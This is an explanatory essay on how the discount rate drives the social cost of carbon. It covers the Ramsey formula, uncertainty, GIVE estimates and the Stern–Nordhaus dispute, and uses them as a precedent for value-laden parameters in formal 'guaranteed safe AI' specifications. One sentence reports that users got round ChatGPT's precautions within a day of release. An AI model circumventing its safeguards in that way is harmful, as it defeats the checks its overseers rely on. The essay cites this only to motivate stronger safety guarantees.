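# Discount rates and the social cost of carbon as a precedent for contested parameters in AI safety specifications

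## Discounting, the social cost of carbon and formal AI safety rules

The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the monetary damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to society. Governments use it to judge whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. Much of the damage from a ton emitted today will occur decades or centuries from now, so the estimate depends on the discount rate, which sets how much weight the future gets. Between 2006 and 2026, the discount rate went from a technical assumption to a subject of dispute among economists, courts and four US administrations.

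Some AI safety researchers propose to govern AI systems by rules written in mathematics. Those rules will need parameters, which are numbers that someone must set before a model or formal rule can yield a result. One parameter might be the acceptable risk of harm. Some of these parameters will reflect value judgments, as the discount rate does. The carbon dispute shows what happened to one such parameter once people outside the modelling teams took an interest in it.

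### Present value

Suppose a payment of $100 is due in 50 years and the discount rate, r, is 3 percent a year. The present value is the sum today that counts as equal to the later payment:

present value = $100 / (1 + r)^50 = $100 / 1.03^50 ≈ $22.81

The everyday reason for this calculation is that $22.81 in an account paying 3 percent a year grows to $100 in 50 years. The present value depends heavily on the rate. At 2 percent the same $100 is worth $37.15 today, and at 5 percent only $8.72.

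The gap widens over longer periods because discounting compounds. *How Do We Price an Unknowable Risk?*, a 2022 essay by the economist R. David Simpson in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the present value of $100 due in 100 years as $24.90 at 1.4 percent, $8.46 at 2.5 percent and about 76 cents at 5 percent. Raising the rate from 1.4 to 5 percent divides the present value by about six over 50 years and by about 33 over a century.

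Anyone can look up the interest rate r for money in a bank, but it is less clear what r should be for harm to people who are not yet born. According to *Social Cost of Carbon 101* (Rennert, Kingdon and Prest, 2019), the discount rate can reflect both evidence and value judgments. Many economists use the Ramsey formula to build the rate from separate assumptions about impatience and future growth.

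### How a ton of carbon dioxide gets a price

An integrated assessment model is a computer model that estimates the economic damage from climate change in each future year. It combines projections of population, economic growth and emissions with a description of how temperature and sea level respond, and uses a set of damage functions to convert warming into monetary losses. A discount rate then converts the yearly damages into a single present value.

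To price a single ton, modellers run the model twice. The first run gives a baseline. The second is identical except for a small extra pulse of carbon dioxide in one year, and the difference in damages between the two runs is what the pulse caused. If ΔD(t) is that difference in year t, per ton of the pulse, then at a constant discount rate

social cost of carbon = sum over all years t of ΔD(t) / (1 + r)^t

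The social cost of carbon is thus a present value, calculated like the $22.81 above but from several centuries of damages instead of one payment.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the most recent full federal estimate in 2023. *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Prest, 2026) describes the method. The projections run to 2300. The model compares the two runs in each of 10,000 scenarios, which differ in population, economic growth, emissions and the response of the climate. The final price is the average of the 10,000 present values. With a near-term discount rate of 2 percent, that average was $190 per metric ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. Some authors quote prices per ton of carbon instead. One ton of carbon makes 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so the same price is about $697 per ton of carbon.

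EPA (2023) defines the social cost of a greenhouse gas such as carbon dioxide as the value of the net harm from adding a small amount of it to the atmosphere. In principle this covers all effects, and the report lists farm output, health, floods, energy supply, conflict, migration and ecosystem services among them. In practice, modellers can count only effects that have been studied well enough to put in a damage function. The 2023 estimate includes temperature-related deaths, crop yields, energy demand, coastal damage and labour productivity. It omits wildfires and biodiversity loss, among other things, and Prest expects that adding the missing categories would raise the estimate.

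Regulators multiply the carbon price by the tons of carbon dioxide a rule keeps out of the air. At the 2023 value, a rule that avoids a million tons is credited with $190 million, which is listed with its other benefits, such as cleaner air or lower fuel bills. High Country News gives the calculation for the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's rule for power plants. The EPA expected the plan to avoid 413 million short tons in 2030, a benefit of about $20 billion for that year at $48 a ton. Because the government used four carbon prices at the time, the agency's own analysis showed a range from $6 billion to $60 billion.

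The price can decide which option looks best. Prest imagines a state agency with three ways to upgrade a building:

| Option | Ordinary cost | Tons of CO2 | Total at $190 a ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | 2 | $780 |
| B | $500 | 1 | $690 |
| C | $800 | 0 | $800 |

If the agency leaves out emissions, A is the cheapest option. A remains cheapest until the social cost of carbon reaches $100 a ton, B is cheapest between $100 and $300, and C is cheapest above $300. The agency would therefore pick B at $190 a ton, but would have picked A at the earlier federal estimate of about $50. A change in the discount rate that moved the social cost of carbon across $100 a ton would change the purchase, even if the agency had learned nothing new about the equipment or the climate.

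How much the table affects decisions depends on the law. Few US statutes require an agency to choose the option with the largest net benefit, according to E&E News' *4 things to know about EPA’s new climate damage metric*, and agencies often pass over a stricter option that their own analysis favours. New York and Illinois use the social cost of carbon more directly, basing payments to certain nuclear plants on it. Prest observes that using it to set what one party pays another tends to be more controversial than using it only to inform a decision.

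The integrated assessment model produces the social cost of carbon, which the regulator then uses as a parameter in its own calculation. A reader of the regulator's table sees $190 a ton, but not the 2 percent discount rate that went into the earlier calculation.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

The AI proposal has a similar structure, with a test of acceptability built on a model of the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that would equip an AI system with a quantitative guarantee of safety. They argue that current testing finds failures but cannot show that none remain. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its public release. They want a standard closer to the one society sets for aircraft and nuclear plants, where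 the developer has to show in advance that the risk is low.

The guarantee needs three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is the formally stated property that the system must satisfy. The verifier is the procedure that, given the world model, proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails to.

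In the example of a self-driving car, the world model would describe traffic scenarios, including the behaviour of other road users, the road layout, the weather and the time of day. Much of this description would be probabilistic. The specification would be a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority to settle conflicts between, say, keeping to the lane and avoiding a pedestrian. The verifier would try to establish that the car's software follows the rulebook in all the modelled scenarios, or breaks it with at most a stated probability. On the road, monitors would check that the world model's assumptions still hold and hand over control to a simpler backup system if they fail.

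A verifier needs a world model because most harms depend on an output's consequences. Without one, it can check only whether a given input leads to a permitted output, but whether medical advice hurts somebody depends on far more than its wording. With a world model, every guarantee holds only relative to that model. A proof that the car is safe among modelled pedestrians covers real pedestrians to the extent that they behave like the modelled ones.

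An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for any such model to be accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They add that every AI safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. The second reply seems fair up to a point, but other people can still miss an assumption that the model's writer has made explicit.

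The value judgments enter mainly through the specification. The paper defines it as having to encode "societal risk criteria", which collective deliberation should "ideally" determine. These criteria could take the form of a curve showing how many accidents of each size society will tolerate per year. The amount of judgment varies with the task. When an AI system translates a program between programming languages, the main requirement is that the new program does what the old one did, so there is little to argue about. There is much more to argue about when ranking the rules for a car that cannot obey all of them.

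In 2026 nobody can give a guarantee of this kind for the general behaviour of a leading AI model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents world models that can be formally analysed as a vision for the next generation of AI agents, and practical work has moved toward narrower targets. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out in 2024 to build support for letting powerful AI act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on such a gatekeeper less likely than before and shifts the effort to tools that let AI agents produce proofs at scale. ARIA has dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight projects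 in cybersecurity. Formal proof has already succeeded in that field with the seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core proven correct, which withstood sustained attack by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter.

Ammann argues that as proof search scales up and proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will have to audit these carefully. The thesis states that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and about trade-offs between competing preferences. It lists as unsolved the questions of how to make those choices legitimate to the people they affect and which institutions could keep them open to challenge.

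The documents in which AI developers now state how their models should behave differ in being written in ordinary language. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) prefer judgment to strict rules and want priorities weighed as a whole. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a public text of rules, defaults and examples for people to read and debate. A reader can object to a sentence in the constitution or the Model Spec without first working out which number encodes the judgment.

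### Visible and contestable parameters

When a formal rule expresses a value judgment as a number, do outsiders notice and dispute it, or do they accept it as a technical detail?

Stating a safety rule formally could make its value judgments easier to dispute or harder to notice. Whoever writes the rule must commit to a figure, and other people can quote that figure, compare it with others and demand a different one. But a specification may contain hundreds of numbers, most of them measurements or engineering tolerances, and it takes some training to pick out the few that express a preference about who should bear a risk. The carbon models are useful evidence because they contain both kinds of number and have been in public use for a long time. The lesson for AI is inferred from the similar construction of the two calculations, and it could fail where they differ.

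The question combines visibility and contestability, which are better kept separate. A parameter is visible when outsiders can learn that it exists, what its value is and how much it changes the result. Someone who knows that the carbon price is $190, and even that it depends on a discount rate, cannot judge the choice of rate without knowing what price another rate would have given. A parameter is contestable when outsiders can bring a challenge to its value to someone who must respond or can change it. A newspaper column attacking the discount rate may help make it visible, but does not make it contestable in this sense.

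A parameter can have the first property without the second, as eleven states discovered during the Biden administration. In February 2021 the Interagency Working Group, the federal body that set common carbon-cost estimates, published interim values for agencies to use, with a central price of $51 per ton of carbon dioxide at a 3 percent discount rate. Simpson lists the alternatives as $14 at 5 percent, $76 at 2.5 percent, and $152 at 3 percent with a more extreme rise in temperature. Anyone could look up the discount rate and see how it affected the price.

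Missouri and other states sued to stop agencies from treating the estimates as binding. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Missouri v. Biden*, they argued that the estimates and the presidential order behind them violated the separation of powers and statutes such as the Clean Air Act. The courts never ruled on those arguments. In October 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the states had shown no concrete injury traceable to the estimates. The states feared what the district court called "hypothetical future regulation possibly derived from" the estimates, as quoted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Missouri v. Biden* (2022). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

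The ruling followed ordinary practice. Courts have traditionally wanted to see harm from a specific rule before hearing a complaint of this sort, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, and a published price harms nobody until an agency relies on it. The states could still sue later, and analysts quoted in Scientific American's *Key Biden Climate Pollution Metric Is Safe—For Now* expected the dispute to return to court once agencies used the price to justify regulations and permits.

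## How the discount rate determines the social cost of carbon

The Interagency Working Group's interim estimate of the social cost of a ton of carbon dioxide was more than five times as high at a discount rate of 2.5 percent as at 5 percent. The group used the same models and damage projections for both estimates.

### From two model runs to one price

In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022), Rennert, Errickson and colleagues apply the two-run method to their own integrated assessment model, the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE). They add a pulse of 0.1 million tons of carbon, or about 367,000 tons of carbon dioxide, in 2020. The extra damage per ton in each year, ΔD(t), is the sum of damages from four sources: deaths from heat and cold, farm losses, energy costs in buildings, and sea-level rise.

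In place of a constant discount rate they use a discount factor, DF(t), which is the value today of one dollar in year t and depends on how fast the economy grows:

social cost of carbon = sum from t = 2020 to 2300 of DF(t) × ΔD(t)

The discount rate matters more when the damage occurs later. Suppose an extra ton did $2 of damage every year from 2020 to 2300. The discounted sum would be $102 at 2 percent and $42 at 5 percent. But modellers commonly assume that climate damage grows with the economy, since a richer world has more to lose. If the $2 grew by 2 percent a year, the sum would be $562 at a 2 percent discount rate and $70 at 5 percent. The gap is wider because more of the damage would fall in distant years, which a high rate discounts to almost nothing.

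Rennert and colleagues' preferred estimate of the social cost of carbon is $185 per ton of carbon dioxide. Deaths contribute $90 of this, farming $84, and sea-level rise only $2. The sea-level figure is small partly because the sea rises slowly, so the worst losses come far in the future, when discounting reduces them most. The model also assumes that coastal regions adapt in the cheapest way.

### The Ramsey formula

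An economist can take the discount rate r from market interest rates or build it from assumptions about what a future dollar will be worth to the people who have it. Economists usually build it with the Ramsey formula, which goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey. *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2014) derives the formula from the choices of an imaginary planner who wants to maximise the total welfare of present and future people.

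The planner assumes that an extra dollar adds less to welfare as people grow richer. If c is consumption per person, the extra welfare from one more dollar is c^(−η), so a 1 percent rise in consumption lowers the value of a dollar by about η percent. The planner also multiplies welfare at time t by e^(−δt), which gives it less weight only because it is later. Now let ε be the sum today that the planner considers as good as $1 at time t. The two are equally good when they add the same weighted welfare:

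ε × c(0)^(−η) = e^(−δt) × c(t)^(−η)

If consumption grows at rate g, then c(t) = c(0) × e^(gt), and the equation becomes

ε = e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

But ε is just the present value of a dollar, which at a constant discount rate would be e^(−rt). Therefore

r = δ + ηg

A planner values a future dollar less partly because the planner is impatient (δ) and partly because the person who receives it will probably be richer (ηg). The rate r applies to money and δ applies to welfare, so a planner who weights all generations equally (δ = 0) will still discount future money as long as the economy grows.

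### What kind of input each term is

The growth rate g is a forecast that will prove right or wrong, but not within the lifetime of anyone alive today. At 1.3 percent a year, consumption per person would be about 13 times today's level in 200 years. Rennert and colleagues use projections in which output per person grows by an average of 0.88 percent a year to 2300, with a 5 to 95 percent range from 0.17 to 2.7 percent. Output per person in 2300 is 1.6 times today's level at the bottom of that range and more than 1,700 times at the top. If people became poorer, ηg would be negative and a future dollar could be worth more than a present one.

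Economists can choose the pure rate of time preference, δ, on ethical grounds. At 0.1 percent a year, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for about 90 percent as much as that of someone living today, and at 2 percent for about 14 percent as much. Many of the thirteen economists who wrote the 2014 paper agree with Ramsey that it is indefensible to give later generations less weight, except perhaps to allow for the chance that they will never exist. Other economists choose δ and η together so that r matches the returns people accept in financial markets, and so infer δ from behaviour. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) describe this split between ethics and markets as central to a decades-long controversy and find both approaches open to criticism.

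A single parameter, the elasticity of marginal utility (η), represents attitudes to inequality between generations, inequality between people alive now, and risk. If one group is twice as rich as another, it should give up at most 2^η dollars for the poorer group to gain $1, which is $2 when η = 1 and $4 when η = 2. In climate policy the richer group is usually future generations, so a high η is a reason for the present generation to spend less on them. As for risk, someone with η = 1 would accept a certain income of about $70,700 in place of an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000, while someone with η = 2 would accept about $66,700.

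A single value of η may not fit all three attitudes, and estimates vary with the evidence used. Arrow and colleagues cite research that infers an average η of 1.6 from British income tax schedules since the Second World War, but an η of 0.7 from decisions about foreign aid. With δ at 0.1 percent and g at 1.3 percent, the tax estimate gives a discount rate of 2.2 percent and the aid estimate gives 1.0 percent.

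People who want larger transfers from rich to poor today have a reason to choose a high η, but in a growing economy a high η raises the discount rate and usually lowers the price of carbon. The standard models do not offset this by counting losses to today's poor more heavily. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves explains that the standard framework treats everybody alive at a given time as equally rich, a simplification she calls "far from innocuous". One way to relax this assumption is to use equity weights, which count a dollar lost by a poorer person more heavily.

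### 1.4 percent against 6 percent

The Stern Review, a study of climate economics that the British government commissioned from the economist Nicholas Stern, used δ = 0.1 percent, η = 1 and g = 1.3 percent:

r = 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, compared this with his guess at what most economists would find decent values, a "trio of twos":

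r = 2% + 2 × 2% = 6%

He found that a loss a century away is worth about 100 times more at 1.4 percent than at 6 percent. That ratio assumes continuous compounding, and with yearly compounding it is about 84. The table gives the present value of $100 of damage at five rates, with yearly compounding:

| Discount rate | Damage in 50 years | Damage in 100 years | Damage in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
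| 1.4% | $49.90 | $24.90 | $6.20 |
| 2% | $37.15 | $13.80 | $1.91 |
| 3% | $22.81 | $5.20 | $0.27 |
| 5% | $8.72 | $0.76 | 0.6 cents |
| 7% | $3.39 | $0.12 | 0.01 cents |

Weitzman also applied the two rates to a decision about whether the world should spend 1 percent of its output now to prevent a loss of 5 percent of output in 100 years. The benefit per dollar of cost is 5 × e^(100 × (g − r)), which is about $4.50 with Stern's values and about 10 cents with the trio of twos. When η = 1, the growth forecast does not affect the result, because r − g equals δ whatever g is. Faster growth makes future people richer, which lowers the value of a dollar to them, but it also increases the output that climate change would damage, and the two effects cancel.

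Impatience (δ) accounts for 1.9 of the 4.6 percentage points between the two rates, and ηg accounts for the other 2.7. With 2 percent growth, two other combinations that Weitzman regards as reasonable also give 6 percent: δ = 1 percent with η = 2.5, and δ = 0 with η = 3. An economist could therefore refuse to discount the welfare of later generations and still arrive at Weitzman's rate. If a government publishes only the discount rate r, outsiders cannot work out what it has assumed about δ and η.

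### Why uncertainty lowers the rate for distant years

So far each calculation has used a single rate for all years. But nobody knows what growth or interest rates will be in a century, and this uncertainty is itself a reason to discount distant years at a lower rate. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that a planner should average the discount factors, and not the rates. Suppose the right rate will turn out to be either 1 percent for good or 5 percent for good, with equal odds. For a payment of $100 the averages are:

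| Years ahead | Value at 1% | Value at 5% | Average value | Single rate with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $90.53 | $61.39 | $75.96 | 2.8% |
| 50 | $60.80 | $8.72 | $34.76 | 2.1% |
| 100 | $36.97 | $0.76 | $18.87 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $13.67 | $0.01 | $6.84 | 1.4% |

If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent, $100 in 100 years is worth an average of $18.87 today. That is more than three times the $5.20 it would be worth at the average rate of 3 percent. Over long periods, almost all of the average value comes from the 1 percent case. Weitzman proved that the single rate that gives the same average value approaches the lowest possible rate in the far future.

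The argument needs uncertainty that persists. If each year's rate were an independent draw, high years would offset low ones and the equivalent rate would stay constant. Uncertain growth works in the same way. When growth varies at random around a known average, the Ramsey formula gains a third term:

r = δ + ηg − ½η²σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth. The extra term lowers the rate because a planner facing an uncertain future wants to save more. With δ = 0, η = 2 and American growth data for 1889 to 1978, Arrow and colleagues find that it lowers r from 3.6 to 3.34 percent at every horizon. They find a much larger effect when average growth is itself unknown. If it is equally likely to be 1 or 3 percent, the rate starts at 3.8 percent and falls to 2 percent after three centuries.

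Some governments had adopted declining rates by the time Arrow and colleagues wrote. France discounted the first 30 years at 4 percent a year and later years at 2 percent, so $100 due in a century had a present value of $7.71, compared with $1.98 at a constant 4 percent.

What counts as uncertainty is open to dispute. In 2001 Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists which rate they would use for climate policy, and turned the spread of their answers into a schedule of rates that fell over time from 4 percent to zero. Arrow and colleagues, Weitzman among them, later distinguished uncertainty about the economy from disagreement about ethics. Events may prove an economist wrong about future growth, but they cannot settle a disagreement over what the present owes to later generations, so it is hard to justify averaging views on that question as if they were forecasts.

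Modellers also cannot simply apply a declining schedule to average damages, because faster growth raises both the damages and the discount rate. Newell, Pizer and Prest (2022), in *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, object that a fixed schedule discounts a dollar of damage in 2200 equally whether income per person has reached $150,000 or $5 million. They instead calculate the rate, r = δ + ηg, separately for each simulated growth path, discount that path's damages at that rate, and then average the results.

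They tested the rule in DICE, a widely used integrated assessment model by the economist William Nordhaus. With a constant discount rate of 3 percent and growth fixed at its average path, the social cost of a ton of carbon dioxide was $56. When they made growth uncertain but kept the rate constant, a few very rich futures with enormous damages raised the mean to $136. Letting the rate vary with growth lowered it to $78.

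Newell and colleagues set the rule's δ and η to the pair of values that best reproduces statistical estimates of how interest rates behave over the long run, given a starting rate. For a starting rate of 3 percent, they get δ = 0.8 percent and η = 1.53, and the equivalent rate falls to about 1 percent by 2300. For 2 percent, they get δ = 0.1 percent and η = 1.25. The Stern Review also uses δ = 0.1 percent, but there it represents the yearly chance of human extinction, so a reader can't tell from the value alone whether it came from a moral argument or from interest rates.

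The interest-rate data are also consistent with a wide range of parameter values. With the same 2 percent starting rate, five other statistical models gave values of δ from 0 to 1.2 percent and of η from 0.51 to 1.34. These differences may not change the carbon price much. With the starting rate held at 3 percent, the mean price in DICE stayed between $65 and $78 per ton of carbon dioxide for every η from 0.35 to 1.53. It exceeded $100 only when η was below 0.12 or above 1.85.

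### How far modern estimates move

Rennert and colleagues apply this rule in GIVE, with slightly different values of δ and η. Their prices are in 2020 dollars per metric ton of carbon dioxide, and the near-term rate is the average over the first decade:

| Near-term rate | δ | η | Mean price | 5 to 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8% | 1.57 | $80 | $12 to $197 |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 1.42 | $118 | $23 to $280 |
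| 2% | 0.2% | 1.24 | $185 | $44 to $413 |
| 1.5% | 0.01% | 1.02 | $308 | $94 to $626 |

Halving the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 percent nearly quadruples the mean social cost of carbon. By comparison, at a 2 percent discount rate, replacing the GIVE model's damage functions with two alternatives from surveys of the research literature changed the mean by between −18 and +11 percent. That comparison probably understates the uncertainty about damages, since GIVE covers only four kinds of damage.

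"Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2" traces how the estimate rose from the $44 per ton that DICE gives with its standard settings to $185. New climate and economic projections, with a 3 percent near-term discount rate, raised it to $59, and new damage functions raised it to $80. Lowering the rate to 2 percent added the remaining $105, or 74 percent of the total increase. That share is so high partly because the rate was changed last. Lowering the rate multiplied the estimate by about 2.3, and if it had done the same to the original $44, it would have added only about $58, or 41 percent of the increase, which is still a very large effect.

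The ranges in the table are also wide. At 2 percent, the social cost of carbon runs from $44 to $413, a larger spread than the one between the four means. This reflects uncertainty about growth, emissions, the climate and the damage it does, which the researchers handle by averaging 10,000 simulations. They do not average over the near-term discount rate, so somebody has to choose it, and the published mean ranges from $80 to $308 depending on the choice.

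## The Stern–Nordhaus dispute

Few people outside climate economics argued about the discount rate until the British government published the Stern Review in late 2006. Its summary put the cost of inaction at 5 percent or more of world output each year, "now and forever", and possibly 20 percent or more. It estimated that holding greenhouse gases to a safer level would cost about 1 percent a year. Stern urged governments to begin deep emissions cuts at once.

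Most earlier models, including Nordhaus's DICE model, had recommended modest cuts at first and much larger ones later, a pattern economists call the climate-policy ramp. Within about three weeks, Nordhaus (2006) finished a reply, *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*. He agreed with Stern that carbon emissions should carry a price, and judged the Review's results right in direction but not in size. He attributed their size to an extreme assumption about discounting.

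### How the Review reached 5 to 20 percent

Stern's team repeatedly ran PAGE2002, an integrated assessment model, with randomly drawn values for its many uncertain inputs. For each run, they calculated the total welfare of present and future people, with δ = 0.1 percent and η = 1. They then calculated the permanent percentage cut in everyone's consumption, starting immediately, that would lower average welfare by as much as climate change does. The 5 to 20 percent range refers to this cut. "Now and forever" describes the unit of measurement, and does not mean that people were already losing 5 percent in 2006.

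The lowest figure, 5 percent, left out harm to health and the environment that has no market price. Including it raised the estimate to about 11 percent. Adding natural feedbacks, such as methane from thawing permafrost, raised it to about 14 percent, and giving extra weight to losses in poor regions raised it to about 20 percent.

Nordhaus compared the 14 percent figure with the yearly losses behind it. In that scenario, the world loses under 1 percent of its output in 2050, 2.9 percent in 2100 and 13.8 percent in 2200. The average loss over the first two centuries is around 5 percent, yet the summary figure is 14.4 percent, higher than the loss in any of those years.

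The explanation is that most of the weight falls after 2200. With η = 1, growth cancels out, as in Weitzman's example, so only δ makes a later percentage loss count for less. At δ = 0.1 percent, the first 200 years receive 18 percent of the total weight and all later years receive 82 percent. If the loss stays at 13.8 percent after 2200, the weighted average is roughly

0.18 × 5% + 0.82 × 13.8% ≈ 12%

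The worst scenarios probably account for the remaining gap, because they lower average welfare by more than their share. At δ = 3 percent, the first two centuries, up to 2200, would receive 99.8 percent of the weight.

### Three runs of DICE

To test whether discounting explained the Review's conclusions, Nordhaus put its assumptions into DICE. The model finds the path of investment and emission cuts that maximizes total welfare, and calculates the carbon price needed to achieve those cuts. Along that path, the price equals the social cost of carbon.

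The first run used Nordhaus's own settings, the second used Stern's δ and η, and the third kept δ at Stern's value but raised η until the model again matched market returns and actual saving. Nordhaus published two versions, the working paper of 2006 and an article in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2007, with different model settings and different prices. All the prices in the table are per ton of carbon:

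| Run | Settings, 2006 | Price for 2005 | Settings, 2007 | Price for 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nordhaus's values | δ = 3%, falling slowly; η = 1 | $17.12 | δ = 1.5%; η = 2 | about $35 |
| 2. Stern's values | δ = 0.1%; η = 1 | $159 | δ = 0.1%; η = 1 | about $360 |
| 3. Low δ, higher η | δ = 0.1%; η = 2.25 | $19.55 | δ = 0.1%; η = 3 | close to run 1 |

Per ton of carbon dioxide, the 2007 prices are about $9.50 in the first run and $98 in the second. In both versions, Stern's values raise the price roughly ninefold or tenfold. They also call for earlier emissions cuts. In the working paper, the best path under Nordhaus's settings cuts emissions by 6 percent in 2005 and 14 percent in 2050, while the best path under Stern's cuts them by 50 percent in 2015.

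The third run complicates Nordhaus's summary in the working paper, which attributes the Review's conclusions to its near-zero "social discount rate", his name for δ. In that run δ is still near zero, but the price is no longer high. A planner can give a person born in 2200 almost the same weight as a person alive today and still recommend the gradual policy, if the planner also thinks an extra dollar benefits the rich much less than the poor. The second run had lowered the discount rate r, and a low δ is only one way to do that.

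According to a footnote in the working paper, matching a 5 percent return on capital when consumption per person grows by 2 percent requires η = 2.5 if δ = 0, or δ = 3 percent if η = 1. So the dispute was as much about Stern's η as about his δ, though most of the moral argument concerned δ.

The runs explain only part of the difference between the two economists. The Review's own estimate was $311 per ton of carbon, about 18 times the price in Nordhaus's first run. Stern's discounting explains a factor of about nine. Nordhaus could not identify the source of the remaining factor of two because the two models differ in too many ways. In the working paper, he also criticises the Review for selecting studies with high damage estimates.

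### The wrinkle

Nordhaus cited the economist Tjalling Koopmans's warning against settling on a value of δ before seeing what it implies. To show what Stern's value implied, he imagined that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will reduce world output very slightly but permanently from 2200, and asked how much people should pay today to remove it.

In the 2006 paper, the wrinkle costs 0.01 percent of output a year, and the Review's method would justify a single payment of 15 percent of one year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. The 2007 article raised the annual loss to 0.1 percent and the justified payment to 56 percent of one year's consumption.

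A few lines of algebra give the second figure. With η = 1, a loss of 0.1 percent lowers welfare by about 0.001 a year. Added up from 200 years ahead with δ = 0.001, the losses come to

0.001 × e^(−0.001 × 200) / 0.001 ≈ 0.82

Giving up a share x of this year's consumption is a loss of −ln(1 − x) in the same units, and the two are equal when x is 56 percent. With δ at 3 percent, the justified payment falls below one cent for every $100 of consumption. For the smaller wrinkle, the same formula gives about 8 percent rather than 15, so the working paper probably made another assumption. Even 8 percent seems a lot to pay to avoid so small a loss.

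Uncertainty makes little difference to this result. If there were only a 10 percent chance that the wrinkle exists, people should still pay almost 2 percent of a year's income to remove it, and they should pay nearly as much if it began in 2400. Nordhaus said this reasoning puts present decisions on a hair trigger. He also worried about its use outside climate policy, where a government might start a war now to prevent a shift in the balance of power two centuries later.

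Someone who accepts Stern's ethics could answer that a permanent loss is not small, since it eventually harms far more people than are alive today. But in their last reply to critics, *Right for the Right Reasons* (Dietz, Anderson and colleagues, 2007), Stern's team granted that δ = 0.1 percent with η = 1 "places a very high weight on the future", and that there was a plausible ethical case for a higher η.

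### Dasgupta and the case against η = 1

The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta made that case, arguing that η = 1 was too low. One of the arguments concerned how much the present generation would have to save. Weitzman gives a simple version. A family that earns a return r on its wealth and saves a share s of its income will see its consumption grow at the rate g = sr. Putting this into the Ramsey formula gives the best share to save:

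s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

If r is 4 percent, Stern's values imply that the family should save 97.5 percent of its income, which nobody does and few would say they ought to do. With δ = 2 percent and η = 2, the family should save 25 percent.

Dietz and colleagues replied that the calculation leaves out technical progress. If new technology will make future generations richer anyway, people have less reason to save for them, and Stern's parameters become compatible with present saving rates. This answers the objection based on the simple formula but only partly answers Nordhaus, because DICE includes technical progress. In the second run the world's net saving rate still almost doubled, which would have required cutting consumption by about 14 percent, or $6 trillion a year.

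Nordhaus also objected that the sacrifice would benefit people much richer than those making it. The Review forecast that average consumption would rise from $7,600 a year in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200. In the high-damage case, climate change would reduce the 2200 figure to $81,000. Nordhaus found the ethical case hardly compelling for asking people on $7,600 to give up some of their income for people on $81,000.

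Stern's team also tested η by comparing two people, one with five times the income of the other. At η = 2, an extra dollar is worth 25 times as much to the poorer person, so taking a dollar from the richer one to give to the poorer one is an improvement even if 96 percent of it is lost. The team doubted that many people would accept this. At η = 3, the value in Nordhaus's 2007 run, more than 99 percent could be lost. Anyone who uses a high η to justify small emission cuts should, if consistent, also support very large transfers to today's poor. Stern's team considered values of η from 1 to 1.5 the most reasonable.

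Weitzman thought the Review was inconsistent on this point. It stressed how badly climate change would hurt poor countries, which matters most if η is high. But it used the lowest η that economists ordinarily consider, which keeps the discount rate down. Nordhaus's comparison has a related weakness because it uses average incomes, and many of the people climate change hurts in 2200 may be far from rich. Dietz and colleagues conceded that their modelling had not dealt adequately with inequality within a generation.

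### Rates from markets and rates from ethics

The disagreement over particular values reflected an older one about whether to base the discount rate on markets or ethics. Economists often call the market-based approach descriptive and the ethics-based approach prescriptive.

Nordhaus's case for market rates begins with the return that money could earn if it were not spent on cutting emissions. At 5 percent a year, $1 grows to about $131 in a century. If spending that dollar on emission cuts would prevent only $50 of damage a century from now, future generations would be better off if it were invested instead. Nordhaus therefore favored investing first in machinery, education and research, including research into low-carbon technology, and shifting toward steeper emission cuts as the world became richer.

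Nordhaus also denied that weighting generations equally was the only respectable ethical view. Each generation might instead owe the next at least as much total capital as it inherited, counting nature and knowledge as capital. Or society might try to help whichever generation is poorest, which in a growing economy would mean consuming more now. These principles lead to very different climate policies, so ethics alone does not determine Stern's numbers.

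Weitzman's objection was more about who should decide. He thought economists were supposed to distinguish their own preferences from other people's, and should at least try to infer society's δ from what people do. He called Stern's position paternalistic and saw the same "philosopher-king" attitude in William Cline. Cline's 1992 book on global warming had used δ = 0, η = 1.5 and 1 percent growth to get a discount rate of 1.5 percent. Nordhaus had much the same argument with Cline then as he would have with Stern in 2006.

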